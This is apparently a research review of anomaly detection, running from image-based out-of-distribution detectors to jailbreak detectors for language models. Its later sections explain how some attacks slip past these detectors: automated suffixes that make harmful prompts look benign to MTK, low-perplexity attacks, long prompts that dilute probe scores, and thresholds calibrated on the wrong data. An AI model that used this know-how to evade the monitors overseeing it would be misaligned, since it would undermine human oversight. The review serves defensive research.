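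A Gaussian distribution shows why the density can be highest where normal inputs practically never fall. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose each number is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest at the centre, where every number is 0. But the squared distance from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squared draws, each 1 on average, so a typical sample lies about √3,072 ≈ 55 from the centre. The standard deviation of that distance is only about 0.7, so practically every sample lies between 52 and 59.

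The density at distance *r* from the centre is proportional to exp(−*r*²/2), so it is highest at the centre, about 10⁶⁶⁷ times higher than at a typical sample. But there is so little space near the centre that nobody would ever draw a sample from there. If 0 stands for medium grey, the centre is a plain grey picture, and a density-based detector would rate it more normal than every real image.

The detector could instead flag any input whose density differs from the usual value in either direction. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a test of this kind in 2019, but it worked less well on single images than on batches. In the Gaussian example, an input with one value of 55.4 and zeros everywhere else has a typical density, even though no sample would look like it. Li and colleagues point out that the many definitions of a typical input can lead to very different results, and that the choice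 among them can be arbitrary.

The Gaussian example shows that such a failure is possible but doesn't fully explain the result with house numbers. RBC Borealis describes later work that found a strong inverse relation between an image's likelihood and its complexity, measured by the size of the compressed file. House numbers are visually simpler than most photographs of animals and vehicles. Other researchers found that the models mainly learned correlations between neighbouring pixels, which many kinds of image share. Correcting for complexity is one remedy, but newer models still have the problem. Li and colleagues report that the Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, could also fail badly at detection.

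Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh made a more general objection, which applies even to a perfect model of the data. A density depends on the coordinates used to describe the input. Suppose the familiar inputs are numbers *x* between 0 and 1 with density 2*x*, so inputs near 1 have the highest density. Now describe the same inputs by *y* = *x*⁴. Changing variables divides the density by 4*x*³, the rate at which *y* changes with *x*, giving 1/(2*x*²). Inputs near 0 now have the highest density. No input has changed and the new description loses no information, but a detector that flags low density would reverse its ranking. The representation inside a neural network is one of many possible choices of coordinates, though pixels may look like a natural choice.

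The ratio between the density of anomalies and the density of familiar data avoids this difficulty, because the change of variables divides both by the same factor. But computing the ratio requires a density for the anomalies, which the developer of an anomaly detector doesn't have. Li and colleagues show how much a detector's performance depends on where the anomalies lie, using an example in which familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and anomalies follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The correct model of the familiar data gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A very inaccurate model, with its mean far below zero, gives 0.92, because it flags only high values and the anomalies are high. If the anomalies had a mean of −2 instead, the inaccurate model's AUROC would fall to 0.08.

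### When detection can be learned

These failures belong to particular methods, and a better method might avoid them. Fang, Li and colleagues asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) what any method could achieve if it trained only on familiar data. They call detection learnable if some training method, given enough examples, comes arbitrarily close on average to the best available detector. The same method has to succeed for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data in a given family.

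They derive a necessary condition. Let *α* be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, and let risk be the average cost of a detector's errors. For every *α*,

lowest overall risk = (1 − *α*) × lowest risk on familiar data + *α* × lowest risk on unfamiliar data.

In effect, one detector must be able to do as well as possible on both familiar and unfamiliar data at once. This may be impossible if the two kinds of data overlap. Suppose 1% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar inputs fall in the same region, and all errors are equally bad. Flagging the whole region is better than accepting it only if more than about 2% of all inputs are unfamiliar. A detector cannot learn whether that is true from its training data, which contain no unfamiliar inputs. Fang and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, no method can learn detection for all possible combinations of data.

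Removing the overlap is not enough. They prove a second impossibility result for families in which familiar and unfamiliar data never overlap. It applies if three conditions hold:

- The available detectors have limited flexibility, in the sense of a finite VC dimension, as ordinary neural networks of a fixed size generally do.
- For every possible input, at least one available detector would flag it.
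- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept as familiar.

Even without overlap, small errors in an estimated density can cause failures, as Fang and colleagues note from earlier work.

They also found that detection is learnable in some cases. If familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap and the detector is built from a standard neural network, detection is learnable when the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. The number of possible digital images is finite, but it is so large that this guarantee may have little practical use. If the space of inputs is bounded and there are finitely many possible distributions of familiar data, detection is learnable exactly when one detector can come close to the best result both on the familiar data and on every kind of unfamiliar data in the family. Detection can also be learnable when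 a minimum distance separates unfamiliar from familiar data.

Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere, and that different settings need different detectors. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends the theory to AUROC and reaches a similar conclusion. Garov and Chaudhuri are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025). They relax the guarantee so that, roughly, the number of examples needed can vary from case to case, which turns several of the negative results positive.

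The theorems therefore don't rule out useful detectors, but they show that success depends on assumptions about the anomalies. The assumption that anomalies lie some minimum distance from normal data fits misuse poorly, because an attacker can often choose how closely a request resembles ordinary ones.

### Current results and the critique of 2025

Researchers call unfamiliar data near-OOD (out-of-distribution) if it resembles the familiar data and far-OOD if it is clearly different. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) describes the contents of OpenOOD, a benchmark that many recent results come from. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, and the far sets include house numbers, textures and handwritten digits. For one trained on ImageNet, one near set is NINCO, whose makers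 checked it by hand to remove pictures of known classes.

The table gives AUROCs from three papers. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) adds a signal for near-OOD data to an existing Mahalanobis distance detector. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses a model trained on images and text, and compares each image with descriptions of things outside the known classes. *AOE* (2026) proposes better labels for the samples in outlier exposure, but the figures here are for its baseline, the maximum softmax probability.

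| Detector | Unfamiliar data | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Don't Replace, Complement*, three networks | averages over several sets | 0.78 to 0.81 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, ImageNet-1k | NINCO; textures | 0.842 | 0.967 |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100; handwritten digits | 0.918 | 1.000 |
| Maximum softmax probability, CIFAR-10 | averages over several sets | 0.880 | 0.907 |
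| Maximum softmax probability, CIFAR-100 | averages over several sets | 0.803 | 0.778 |

Recent detectors identify some kinds of unfamiliar pictures very well, and the worst failures of 2021 are not typical of them. They still do much worse when the new classes resemble the old ones. In the last row, however, AUROC is lower on far sets than on near ones, so pictures that look very different to a person aren't always easy for a detector to identify as unfamiliar.

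The detector with an AUROC of 0.842 on NINCO still missed 61% of those images when it accepted 95% of familiar ones.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a harder test from mistakes in ImageNet. Earlier reviewers had failed to assign 2,597 of its 50,000 validation images to any of the 1,000 classes. Human annotators re-examined these and found 655 that clearly showed something outside those classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, which had been labelled an electric ray. Every combination of classifier and detector missed at least 51% of these images at the same threshold. The best detector built on a classifier trained for ImageNet missed 64.4%. The set is small, and people had already mistaken every image in it for a known class, so it is a poor measure of average performance but a fairer model of an attacker who tries to blend in.

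Li and colleagues think better scores will not solve the problem. In their view, the methods test whether the classifier is uncertain or its representation is unusual, when the real question is whether the input comes from a different source. They tested 54 networks to see whether size and more training data would help. Performance improved with size, but slowly. Their largest network, trained on images from across the internet, still had an irreducible error of more than 5% on one set of near-OOD images, as measured by their linear oracle. The best available score did considerably worse than the oracle. Much of that gap disappeared when they used knowledge of the anomalies to select the most useful features.

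This partly changes the 2021 explanation. Small classifiers, such as the one that confused dogs with cats, may not represent the necessary information. Large networks usually do represent most of it, and the harder problem is finding it without examples. The same may well be true for detectors that read a language model's internal state.

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026), an independent researcher, largely accepts the critique but shows that a faulty benchmark can make a detector look worse than it is. In one test on scanned documents, a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance. The supposedly new class, memos, was already in the training data, so the detector was right to treat it as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from training, the AUROC rose to 0.911. But in 19 settings without this error, a classifier trained on labelled anomalies still did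 better than every detector trained without them.

The best defence of these methods is that a score can measure the wrong thing and still rank inputs usefully, just as body temperature is a useful sign of infection although it doesn't measure infection directly. Many of the far-OOD results support this, and Li and colleagues acknowledge reasonable performance on some benchmarks. The defence is much weaker for anomalies close to normal data, where the score is more often a poor guide to whether an input is anomalous. It also assumes that nobody is trying to make the score misleading.

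### Anomalies made on purpose

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Training classifiers to resist such changes has been very difficult, so many researchers tried to detect altered inputs instead. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detection is not much easier.

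Consider a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust for a particular picture up to a distance *ε* if it classifies the original correctly and, for every altered version within that distance, either gives the correct class or rejects it. From any such detector, Tramèr constructs a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to *ε*/2. It works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the input. If the detector gives a class, use that class.
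2. If the detector rejects the input, search all pictures within *ε*/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use the class of that picture.
3. If there is no such picture, guess.

To prove this, suppose an attacker has moved a picture by at most *ε*/2. The detector accepts the original, which is within *ε*/2 of the altered version, so the search must find an accepted picture. Any picture it finds is at most *ε*/2 from the altered version and therefore at most *ε* from the original. The detector is robust over that range and accepted the picture, so it assigns the correct class. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust up to *ε*/2 yields a detector robust up to *ε*.

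The search in the second step would take far too long with a real neural network to build useful classifiers this way, but the construction can be used to check claims about detectors. One detector supposedly achieved 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 2.9, by a standard measure of distance. If that were true, the construction would give a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of up to 1.45, compared with 30% for the best known classifier. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a similar breakthrough, which none of their developers had mentioned. One of the 12 used the Mahalanobis distance.

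The robustness that developers claimed for their detectors was more likely due to errors in testing than to a breakthrough. Most had tested their detectors only on a fixed set of attacks, not on an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the detector. Later researchers broke many of the detectors with stronger attacks. One detector's developers claimed it was robust to changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest picture of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could turn one digit into another, so no detector could have been that robust.

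Tramèr's theorem shows that robust detection is about as hard as robust classification, apart from the factor of two and the computing time. It does not show that robust detection is impossible. Even the claims he questioned might be plausible if slow methods could produce much more robust classifiers than fast ones, but he saw little evidence that they could. The theorem does not cover unfamiliar inputs that nobody has designed to deceive, such as the dogs in the earlier experiment.

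The proof also applies only in a limited way to jailbreaks. It needs a measure of distance under which two changes of a given size add up to a change at most twice that size. Tramèr notes that even some attacks on images, such as covering part of a picture with a patch, lack such a measure. A new jailbreak may share hardly any words with the request it disguises, and there is no agreed limit on how far an attacker may rewrite that request.

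## Jailbreak detectors on real user traffic: unusual requests mistaken for malicious ones

Developers of jailbreak detectors have borrowed many of their methods from the image experiments. But chatbot requests vary so much that a harmless question about a medical scan may differ more from a detector's sample of ordinary requests than a carefully written jailbreak does. Researchers have measured how often several kinds of detector mistake unusual but harmless requests for malicious ones.

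### Perplexity filters

One of the oldest kinds of jailbreak detector measures how predictable the text of a prompt is. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*, the perplexity of a text with *n* tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σᵢ log *p*ᵢ)

A perplexity filter flags any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. Less predictable text has higher perplexity, and a text whose tokens all had a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. Ordinary prose is fairly predictable, but some jailbreaks contain a string that was found by automated search and looks like gibberish.

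*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) compares a filter that measures the perplexity of the whole prompt with one that measures it in short windows. The windows help because a long ordinary passage can hide a short strange one. For example, if 90 tokens in a 100-token prompt each have a probability of 1/20 and the other ten each have a probability of 1/5,000, the prompt's overall perplexity is only about 35, but a window containing just those ten has a perplexity of 5,000. When the researchers also optimised attacks for low perplexity, nearly all the attacks passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. The filters could also flag harmless prompts.

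Perplexity is much less useful against jailbreaks that people can read. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against readable attacks. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), one automated attack raised the average perplexity of only nine of 21 prompts, and the maximum perplexity of only two. Perplexity also varied so much between prompts that any threshold would have caused many false alarms or many misses.

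### JailDAM and the medical images

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a smaller set of numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. An autoencoder trained only on benign inputs should reconstruct those well and unfamiliar inputs badly, so its reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score. *JailDAM* (2025) uses this method for vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. Its autoencoder trains without any real jailbreaks, although the developers used GPT-4o to generate 40 sample concepts for each category of harmful content.

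*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tests what happens when the benign inputs are unfamiliar too. The researchers trained JailDAM's autoencoder on 80% of a set of general questions about pictures, then tested it on the other 20% plus malicious prompts. The AUROC was 0.913, and 95% of the alarms were real. They then added two new kinds of benign input, questions about medical images and instructions without any picture. The AUROC fell to 0.706 and only 57% of the alarms were real, though the detector still caught 95% of the malicious prompts.

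The average reconstruction error was 0.099 for the familiar benign questions, 0.158 for the malicious prompts and 0.166 for the medical questions. The detector therefore rated the average medical question as slightly more suspicious than the average attack, and the two sets of scores overlapped almost completely. The instructions without pictures had lower errors and caused fewer problems. Some of the fall in precision occurred because adding benign inputs to a test lowers the base rate of attacks. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so its fall is better evidence that the detector confused unfamiliar inputs with malicious ones.

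The same paper proposes contrastive scoring, which compares a prompt with examples of both classes:

score = distance to the nearest benign cluster − distance to the nearest malicious cluster

In this version, each collection of training prompts forms one cluster, and distance is measured by Mahalanobis distance. A second version uses individual examples instead of clusters, and subtracts the distance to the 50th-nearest malicious example from the distance to the 50th-nearest benign one. If a medical question is at a distance of 9 from the nearest benign cluster and 14 from the nearest malicious one, an ordinary anomaly detector uses only the 9 and might flag it, but the question's contrastive score is 9 − 14 = −5. A jailbreak at a distance of 9 from the nearest benign cluster and 4 from the nearest malicious one scores +5.

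The subtraction approximates the density ratio from the image experiments. That ratio requires a density for the anomalies, which the malicious examples provide here. This makes the method less of an anomaly detector, and its success with novel misuse depends on how closely new attacks resemble those examples.

Both versions measure distances in the representations of the model that the detector protects. They take the representation of the prompt's last token at a middle layer, typically about 4,000 numbers, and a small network trained to separate benign and malicious examples reduces it to 256 numbers. The researchers trained on 1,000 benign and 1,000 malicious prompts and tested on different collections, including a type of attack held out from training. The last two rows give averages over 20 runs on LLaVA, an open vision-language model, at the layer that worked best.

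| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailDAM with contrastive scoring | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| Contrastive scoring with clusters | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| Contrastive scoring with nearest examples | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |

Contrastive scoring helps, but a false-positive rate of 10% is far too high for a service whose users are nearly all legitimate. On a second model, Qwen2.5-VL, the rate was between 18% and 25%. The researchers reply that an operator could set a stricter threshold, with fewer than 1% false positives, and that an AUROC close to 0.99 indicates the detection rate would stay high. A later study of text models shows why that inference is unsafe. Both versions also failed on attacks spread over several turns of a conversation until they had five to ten examples of them.

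### What a linear probe learns

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's representation of a prompt. It multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*_d*h*_d + *b*

Developers fit the weights on prompts labelled benign or malicious. The probe costs very little to run, since the model computes the representation anyway.

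A probe can easily find a difference between jailbreaks and benign prompts. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) report in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* that the two form clearly separate groups in the representations of several open models. But the two groups may differ in many ways besides harmfulness, and training doesn't favour harmfulness over the other differences.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. On new prompts from the same collections as the training data, the probes were correct more than 98% of the time. They detected between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two other malicious collections, and flagged 5% to 21% of the prompts in an unfamiliar benign collection. Probes on the largest models did no better than those on the small ones.

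To test what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful part of each malicious prompt with something harmless but kept the grammar, for example turning a question about making a weapon into one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. After GPT-4o had rephrased them, the probes accepted 83% to 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data.

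This is good evidence that these probes relied on phrasing and trigger words. But each was trained on only one benign collection and one malicious one. The benign examples were mostly instructions and the malicious examples mostly questions, so a probe could score well by telling questions from instructions. Lee and Kang found much the same with images, where detectors learned to recognise which collection an image came from. The probe experiments don't show that a probe with more varied training would fail the same way.

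### MTK: comparing a prompt with reference prompts at every layer

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each producing a new representation of it. Most detectors use only one layer or a few. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces MTK, a detector that uses all of them. MTK compares each new prompt with 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. The malicious references are harmful requests made plainly, without a jailbreak. A quarter of the benign references are harmless requests that contain alarming words, which should reduce the kind of false alarms the probes raised.

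1. At each layer, MTK sorts the 1,600 reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt.
2. It finds the ten nearest benign references and averages their positions in the sorted list.
3. It puts the averages from all the layers in order, which gives a sequence of numbers.
4. It scores how unusual this sequence is among the sequences of benign prompts.

If the ten nearest references are all benign, they occupy positions 1 to 10 and their average position is 5.5. If 20 malicious references are closer than any benign one, the ten nearest benign references occupy positions 21 to 30 and their average position is 25.5. The last step uses an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the benign data at random and treats a point as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest.

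Zhang and colleagues expected a jailbreak to start near the malicious references and move towards the benign ones in deeper layers, as its wording overrides the harmful request it contains. They report a mean AUROC of 0.94 across ten kinds of attack and four models. On Llama-2, MTK detected 95% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words.

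They also tested attacks designed with knowledge of the detector. MTK still detected 76% of these on Llama-2 and 85% on Vicuna, while four other detectors each caught 28% or less of similar attacks. MTK's developers designed the attacks themselves, so a determined outsider might do better. Later researchers broke many image detectors whose developers had also designed their own test attacks.

### Thresholds set on the wrong prompts

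In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) retested MTK and three other detectors that read a model's internal state. The first is a linear probe trained on MTK's reference prompts. The second, GradSafe, compares gradients, which describe how training on a prompt would change the model's parameters. The third, HiddenDetect, measures how far a prompt's representation points in the direction associated with refusals. The study also included a windowed perplexity filter as a simple baseline. The tests used twelve families of published jailbreaks and four open chat models from before 2025 (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna), each with seven or eight billion parameters.

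Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold to flag about 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured how often the same threshold flagged legitimate prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of messages that real users had sent to chatbots. They use the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep the same false-positive rate on different legitimate prompts.

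The thresholds were meant to flag 5% of legitimate prompts, but they transferred badly to real user traffic. MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the legitimate ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. For a service with a million legitimate requests a day, that would mean 116,000 to 272,000 false alarms instead of the intended 50,000. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had false-alarm rates above 5%.

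Chance explains only a little of this. With 200 calibration prompts, a false-positive rate of up to about 9% would not be surprising, but most of the results were higher. Equally small samples of ToxicChat gave MTK better thresholds than Dolly did, so sample size was not the main problem. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak also made little difference. Part of the cause was probably that 300 of the benign reference prompts for MTK and the probe also came from Dolly, so new Dolly prompts looked especially normal and received low scores. That made the threshold too low for prompts from other sources.

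An operator can correct the false-positive rate by using real users' prompts to set the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues did this with about 1,000 prompts from ToxicChat. Most detectors then had a false-positive rate close to 5% on other ToxicChat prompts, but the detection rate fell. The table gives the linear probe's results, with detection rates averaged over the twelve families.

| Model | False-positive rate on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Detection rate, Dolly threshold | Detection rate, ToxicChat threshold |
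|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

Some of the probe's apparent success came from a threshold that no operator could use on real traffic. Thresholds set on ToxicChat worked fairly well on WildChat, and vice versa, though not perfectly. Operators would still need to check their thresholds regularly, because their traffic changes over months.

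### How a detector with an AUROC of 0.918 can miss almost everything

With the threshold set on ToxicChat, MTK's average detection rate was between 55% and 74%, depending on the model, but it almost never caught some families of attacks. One of these families adds a suffix found by automated search to a harmful request. On Llama-3, MTK detected only 0.2% of these prompts, despite an AUROC of 0.918 for the family.

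These two numbers are compatible. AUROC is the share of legitimate prompts that score below a malicious one, averaged over all the malicious prompts. To raise an alarm at a false-positive rate of 5%, a malicious prompt has to score above 95% of legitimate prompts. If every malicious prompt in a family scores above exactly 92% of legitimate prompts, the AUROC is 0.92 and the detection rate is zero, but the detector would catch the whole family if the operator accepted a false-positive rate of 9%. In general, a detector can have an AUROC of almost 1 − *f* and still catch nothing at a false-positive rate of *f*, so at a rate of 1%, even an AUROC just below 0.99 doesn't guarantee that it will catch any malicious prompts.

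MTK's scores on Llama-2 came close to this extreme case. The AUROC for the suffix family was 0.942, and the detection rate rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. If malicious and legitimate scores had been Gaussian with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.918 would have meant detecting about 63% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. Instead, the suffix prompts had very similar scores, nearly all just below the threshold.

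The operator could therefore have caught the whole family on Llama-2 by setting a threshold that allowed slightly more false alarms. But the operator would need examples of the attack to know which threshold to set. A program that examined the whole stream of scores, rather than one prompt at a time, might detect such a cluster without examples.

MTK gave the family low scores because the suffix changed how the model represented the prompts. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, the suffix prompts had fewer malicious references near them than benign prompts did, so by that measure they looked more benign than real benign prompts. All the suffix prompts in the test set contained the same harmful request, so Tehabsim and colleagues tested 850 different requests to check that the result didn't depend on that one. On Llama-3, MTK detected 0.7% of them with the suffix and 96.9% without it. On Vicuna,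 it detected 1.8% with the suffix and only 6.7% without it, so something else must also have hidden those requests.

The perplexity filter, by contrast, caught every prompt in the suffix family on three of the four models, but it missed most of the other attacks. The table shows the range of results across the four models at false-positive rates of about 5% and 1%, with thresholds set on real users' prompts.

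| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean detection rate at 5% | Mean detection rate at 1% | Suffix family at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.912 to 0.962 | 55% to 74% | 13% to 37% | 0% to 0.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.786 to 0.947 | 35% to 70% | 18% to 22% | 0% to 10% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 to 0.930 | 9% to 53% | 1% to 27% | 0% |
| Linear probe | 0.881 to 0.950 | 40% to 71% | 19% to 42% | 0% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.521 to 0.595 | 12% to 25% | 9% to 17% | 25% to 100% |

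With the false-positive rate set at 1%, no detector that reads internal representations had a mean detection rate above 41.6%. Even a 1% rate allows many false alarms. If one request in 10,000 were malicious, only about 0.4% of the best detector's alarms would be for malicious requests.

Running a perplexity filter alongside an internal detector would cover more families of jailbreaks, but their false alarms would add up. Two detectors that each flag 1% of legitimate prompts could together flag up to 2%.

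### Changing the reference prompts

MTK's developers chose its reference prompts at random from larger collections, and its results can depend heavily on which prompts are drawn. When Tehabsim and colleagues drew new references for Mistral and kept everything else the same, detection of the suffix family ranged from 0% to 100%. They also ran MTK's full evaluation with about 50 random seeds, which determine the references and the other random choices. The published seeds ranked first by mean AUROC on three models and second on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about the reason, but an operator who draws new references should expect somewhat worse results than the published ones.

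A few references can change the ranking. On Llama-2, three badly formatted entries in the bank often appeared close to the suffix prompts. Over 50 draws, the AUROC for the suffix family tended to be higher when the bank contained more such entries (rank correlation 0.83).

A random draw changes many references at once, so Tehabsim and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious references with prompts built like those in the suffix family, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful requests. Each time, they retrained the isolation forest and reset the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. The figures below are detection rates averaged over three sets of references.

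| Model | Prompts tested | Original references | Ordinary replacements | Suffix-like replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | suffix family | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| | other eleven families | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | suffix family | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% |
| | other eleven families | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | suffix family | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% |
| | other eleven families | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
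| Vicuna | suffix family | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% |
| | other eleven families | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the detector went from missing nearly all suffix attacks to catching all of them with the new references, but its detection rate for the other attack families fell by six or seven percentage points. The control, which used ordinary replacements, had almost no effect on these two models, so the suffix-like prompts must have caused both changes. On Llama-2, detection of the other families fell about as much in the control, so that drop probably had little to do with the suffix. On Mistral, detection got worse for all attacks, and the rate for the other families fell by four-fifths.

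The experiment also shows that a detector's design alone may determine little of what it catches. With the same method, changing a quarter of the malicious references made the difference between MTK catching all of a family and almost none of it. Anyone repairing the detector by changing its references would need examples of the new attack, and would then have to test every older family again.

All these results come from small models and from attackers who submitted published jailbreaks without trying to evade the detectors. Adaptive attackers would presumably do better. Larger models may have more useful representations, although Wang and colleagues' probes didn't improve with model size. Tehabsim and colleagues themselves adapted GradSafe and HiddenDetect to some of the models, so the table isn't a fair ranking of detectors. The benign labels on WildChat prompts are automatic and may contain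 errors.

The detection rates also count prompts whether or not they would have worked. Tehabsim and colleagues examined 40 replies that an automated judge had labelled harmful and found that only three contained harmful content that someone could act on. A missed prompt is not necessarily a successful attack, so the rates may overstate how much real misuse would get through.

### Google's probes for Gemini

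In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe detectors for a much larger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, using labelled examples of attacks and legitimate requests, some of which were defensive security questions that closely resemble attacks. These probes are therefore narrow classifiers rather than anomaly detectors, and their training was more varied than that of the probes in *False Sense of Security*.

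The probes still had trouble with distribution shift, especially when they were trained on short prompts and then applied to long ones. A simple probe averages the scores of all tokens in a prompt. Suppose it raises an alarm when the mean is above 0, and an attack contains ten harmful tokens that score 5 each, while all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 20 tokens, the mean is 2 and the probe catches the attack. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the mean is about −1 and the probe misses it. An existing alternative, which gives more weight to tokens that seem important, raised too many false alarms on long prompts.

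Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much, so Kramár and colleagues changed how the probe combines its scores. One design, MultiMax, adds up the highest token score from each of several sets of weights. Another takes a weighted average of the scores over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. In the example, both would detect the harmful passage however long the rest of the prompt was. The best probes performed about as well as a separate language model instructed to detect misuse, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

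The probe's score can also determine which prompts go to a language model. In this arrangement, called a cascade, the system accepts prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. When Kramár and colleagues sent 8% of the prompts to the language model, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margin of error was wide. They attribute the improvement partly to language models being more robust to distribution shift.

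Even with better designs, the probes generalised broadly only when the training data were also diverse. Jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remained partly unsolved, and the techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

A cascade could help with some novel misuse, depending on how the first detector ranks it. MTK ranked the suffix family on Llama-2 so high that lowering its threshold to send about 8% of legitimate prompts to a second model would have sent the entire family too. On Llama-3, however, HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.090 for the same family, meaning it scored the typical attack below about nine in ten legitimate prompts. A cascade built on that detector would have accepted nearly all of the attacks without sending them to the second model.

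## A jailbreak detector followed for ten months

Tehabsim and colleagues tested each detector on a fixed set of published attacks. A provider's detector encounters new attacks over months, and the provider can retrain it during that time. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023, then measured how quickly a detector becomes outdated and whether it can keep up without people labelling new attacks.

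### Putting dates on jailbreaks

The dataset covers only universal jailbreaks, reusable templates that work with many harmful requests. Piet and colleagues left out attacks spread over several turns, jailbreaks written for a single request, and attacks generated by automated search. They also assumed that attackers don't try to evade the detector.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted templates and voted on them. Nobody recorded how often people used each template, so Piet and colleagues estimated this from the votes in 188 archived copies of the site. A template entered their simulation on the day it received the most votes. They drew ten jailbreaks at random for each day. About half the draws imitated novices, who favored templates with many votes, and the rest imitated experienced users, who favored templates that were gaining votes quickly.

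Another 900 or so come from JailbreakHub, a dataset of prompts from internet forums. Its labels were poor, so the researchers discarded about two-thirds of the 2,674 distinct prompts labelled as jailbreaks. Many of the discarded prompts were stories written for one purpose, and others were harmful requests without a jailbreak. The researchers paired each template that lacked a request with a different harmful one, so that a detector could not succeed by memorising common requests.

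The benign prompts come from WildChat. To find jailbreaks among them, the researchers had the open model Mistral answer every prompt, then read the 1,200 prompts whose answers an automated filter flagged as harmful. They found 54 jailbreaks. Any jailbreak that failed against Mistral would have remained among the benign prompts, and if the detector flagged it, that would count as a false alarm.

Sampling by votes assumes that popularity on one website reflects actual use. It also makes the data less varied than the total suggests, because the 3,000 draws came from only 74 templates, an average of about 40 draws each. A detector that learns a template when it first appears can recognise many later copies. Sampling by votes also misses attacks that people keep secret. An undated blog post, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, suggests that well-funded groups may be saving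 jailbreaks for more capable models, but this is speculation.

### A detector trained once

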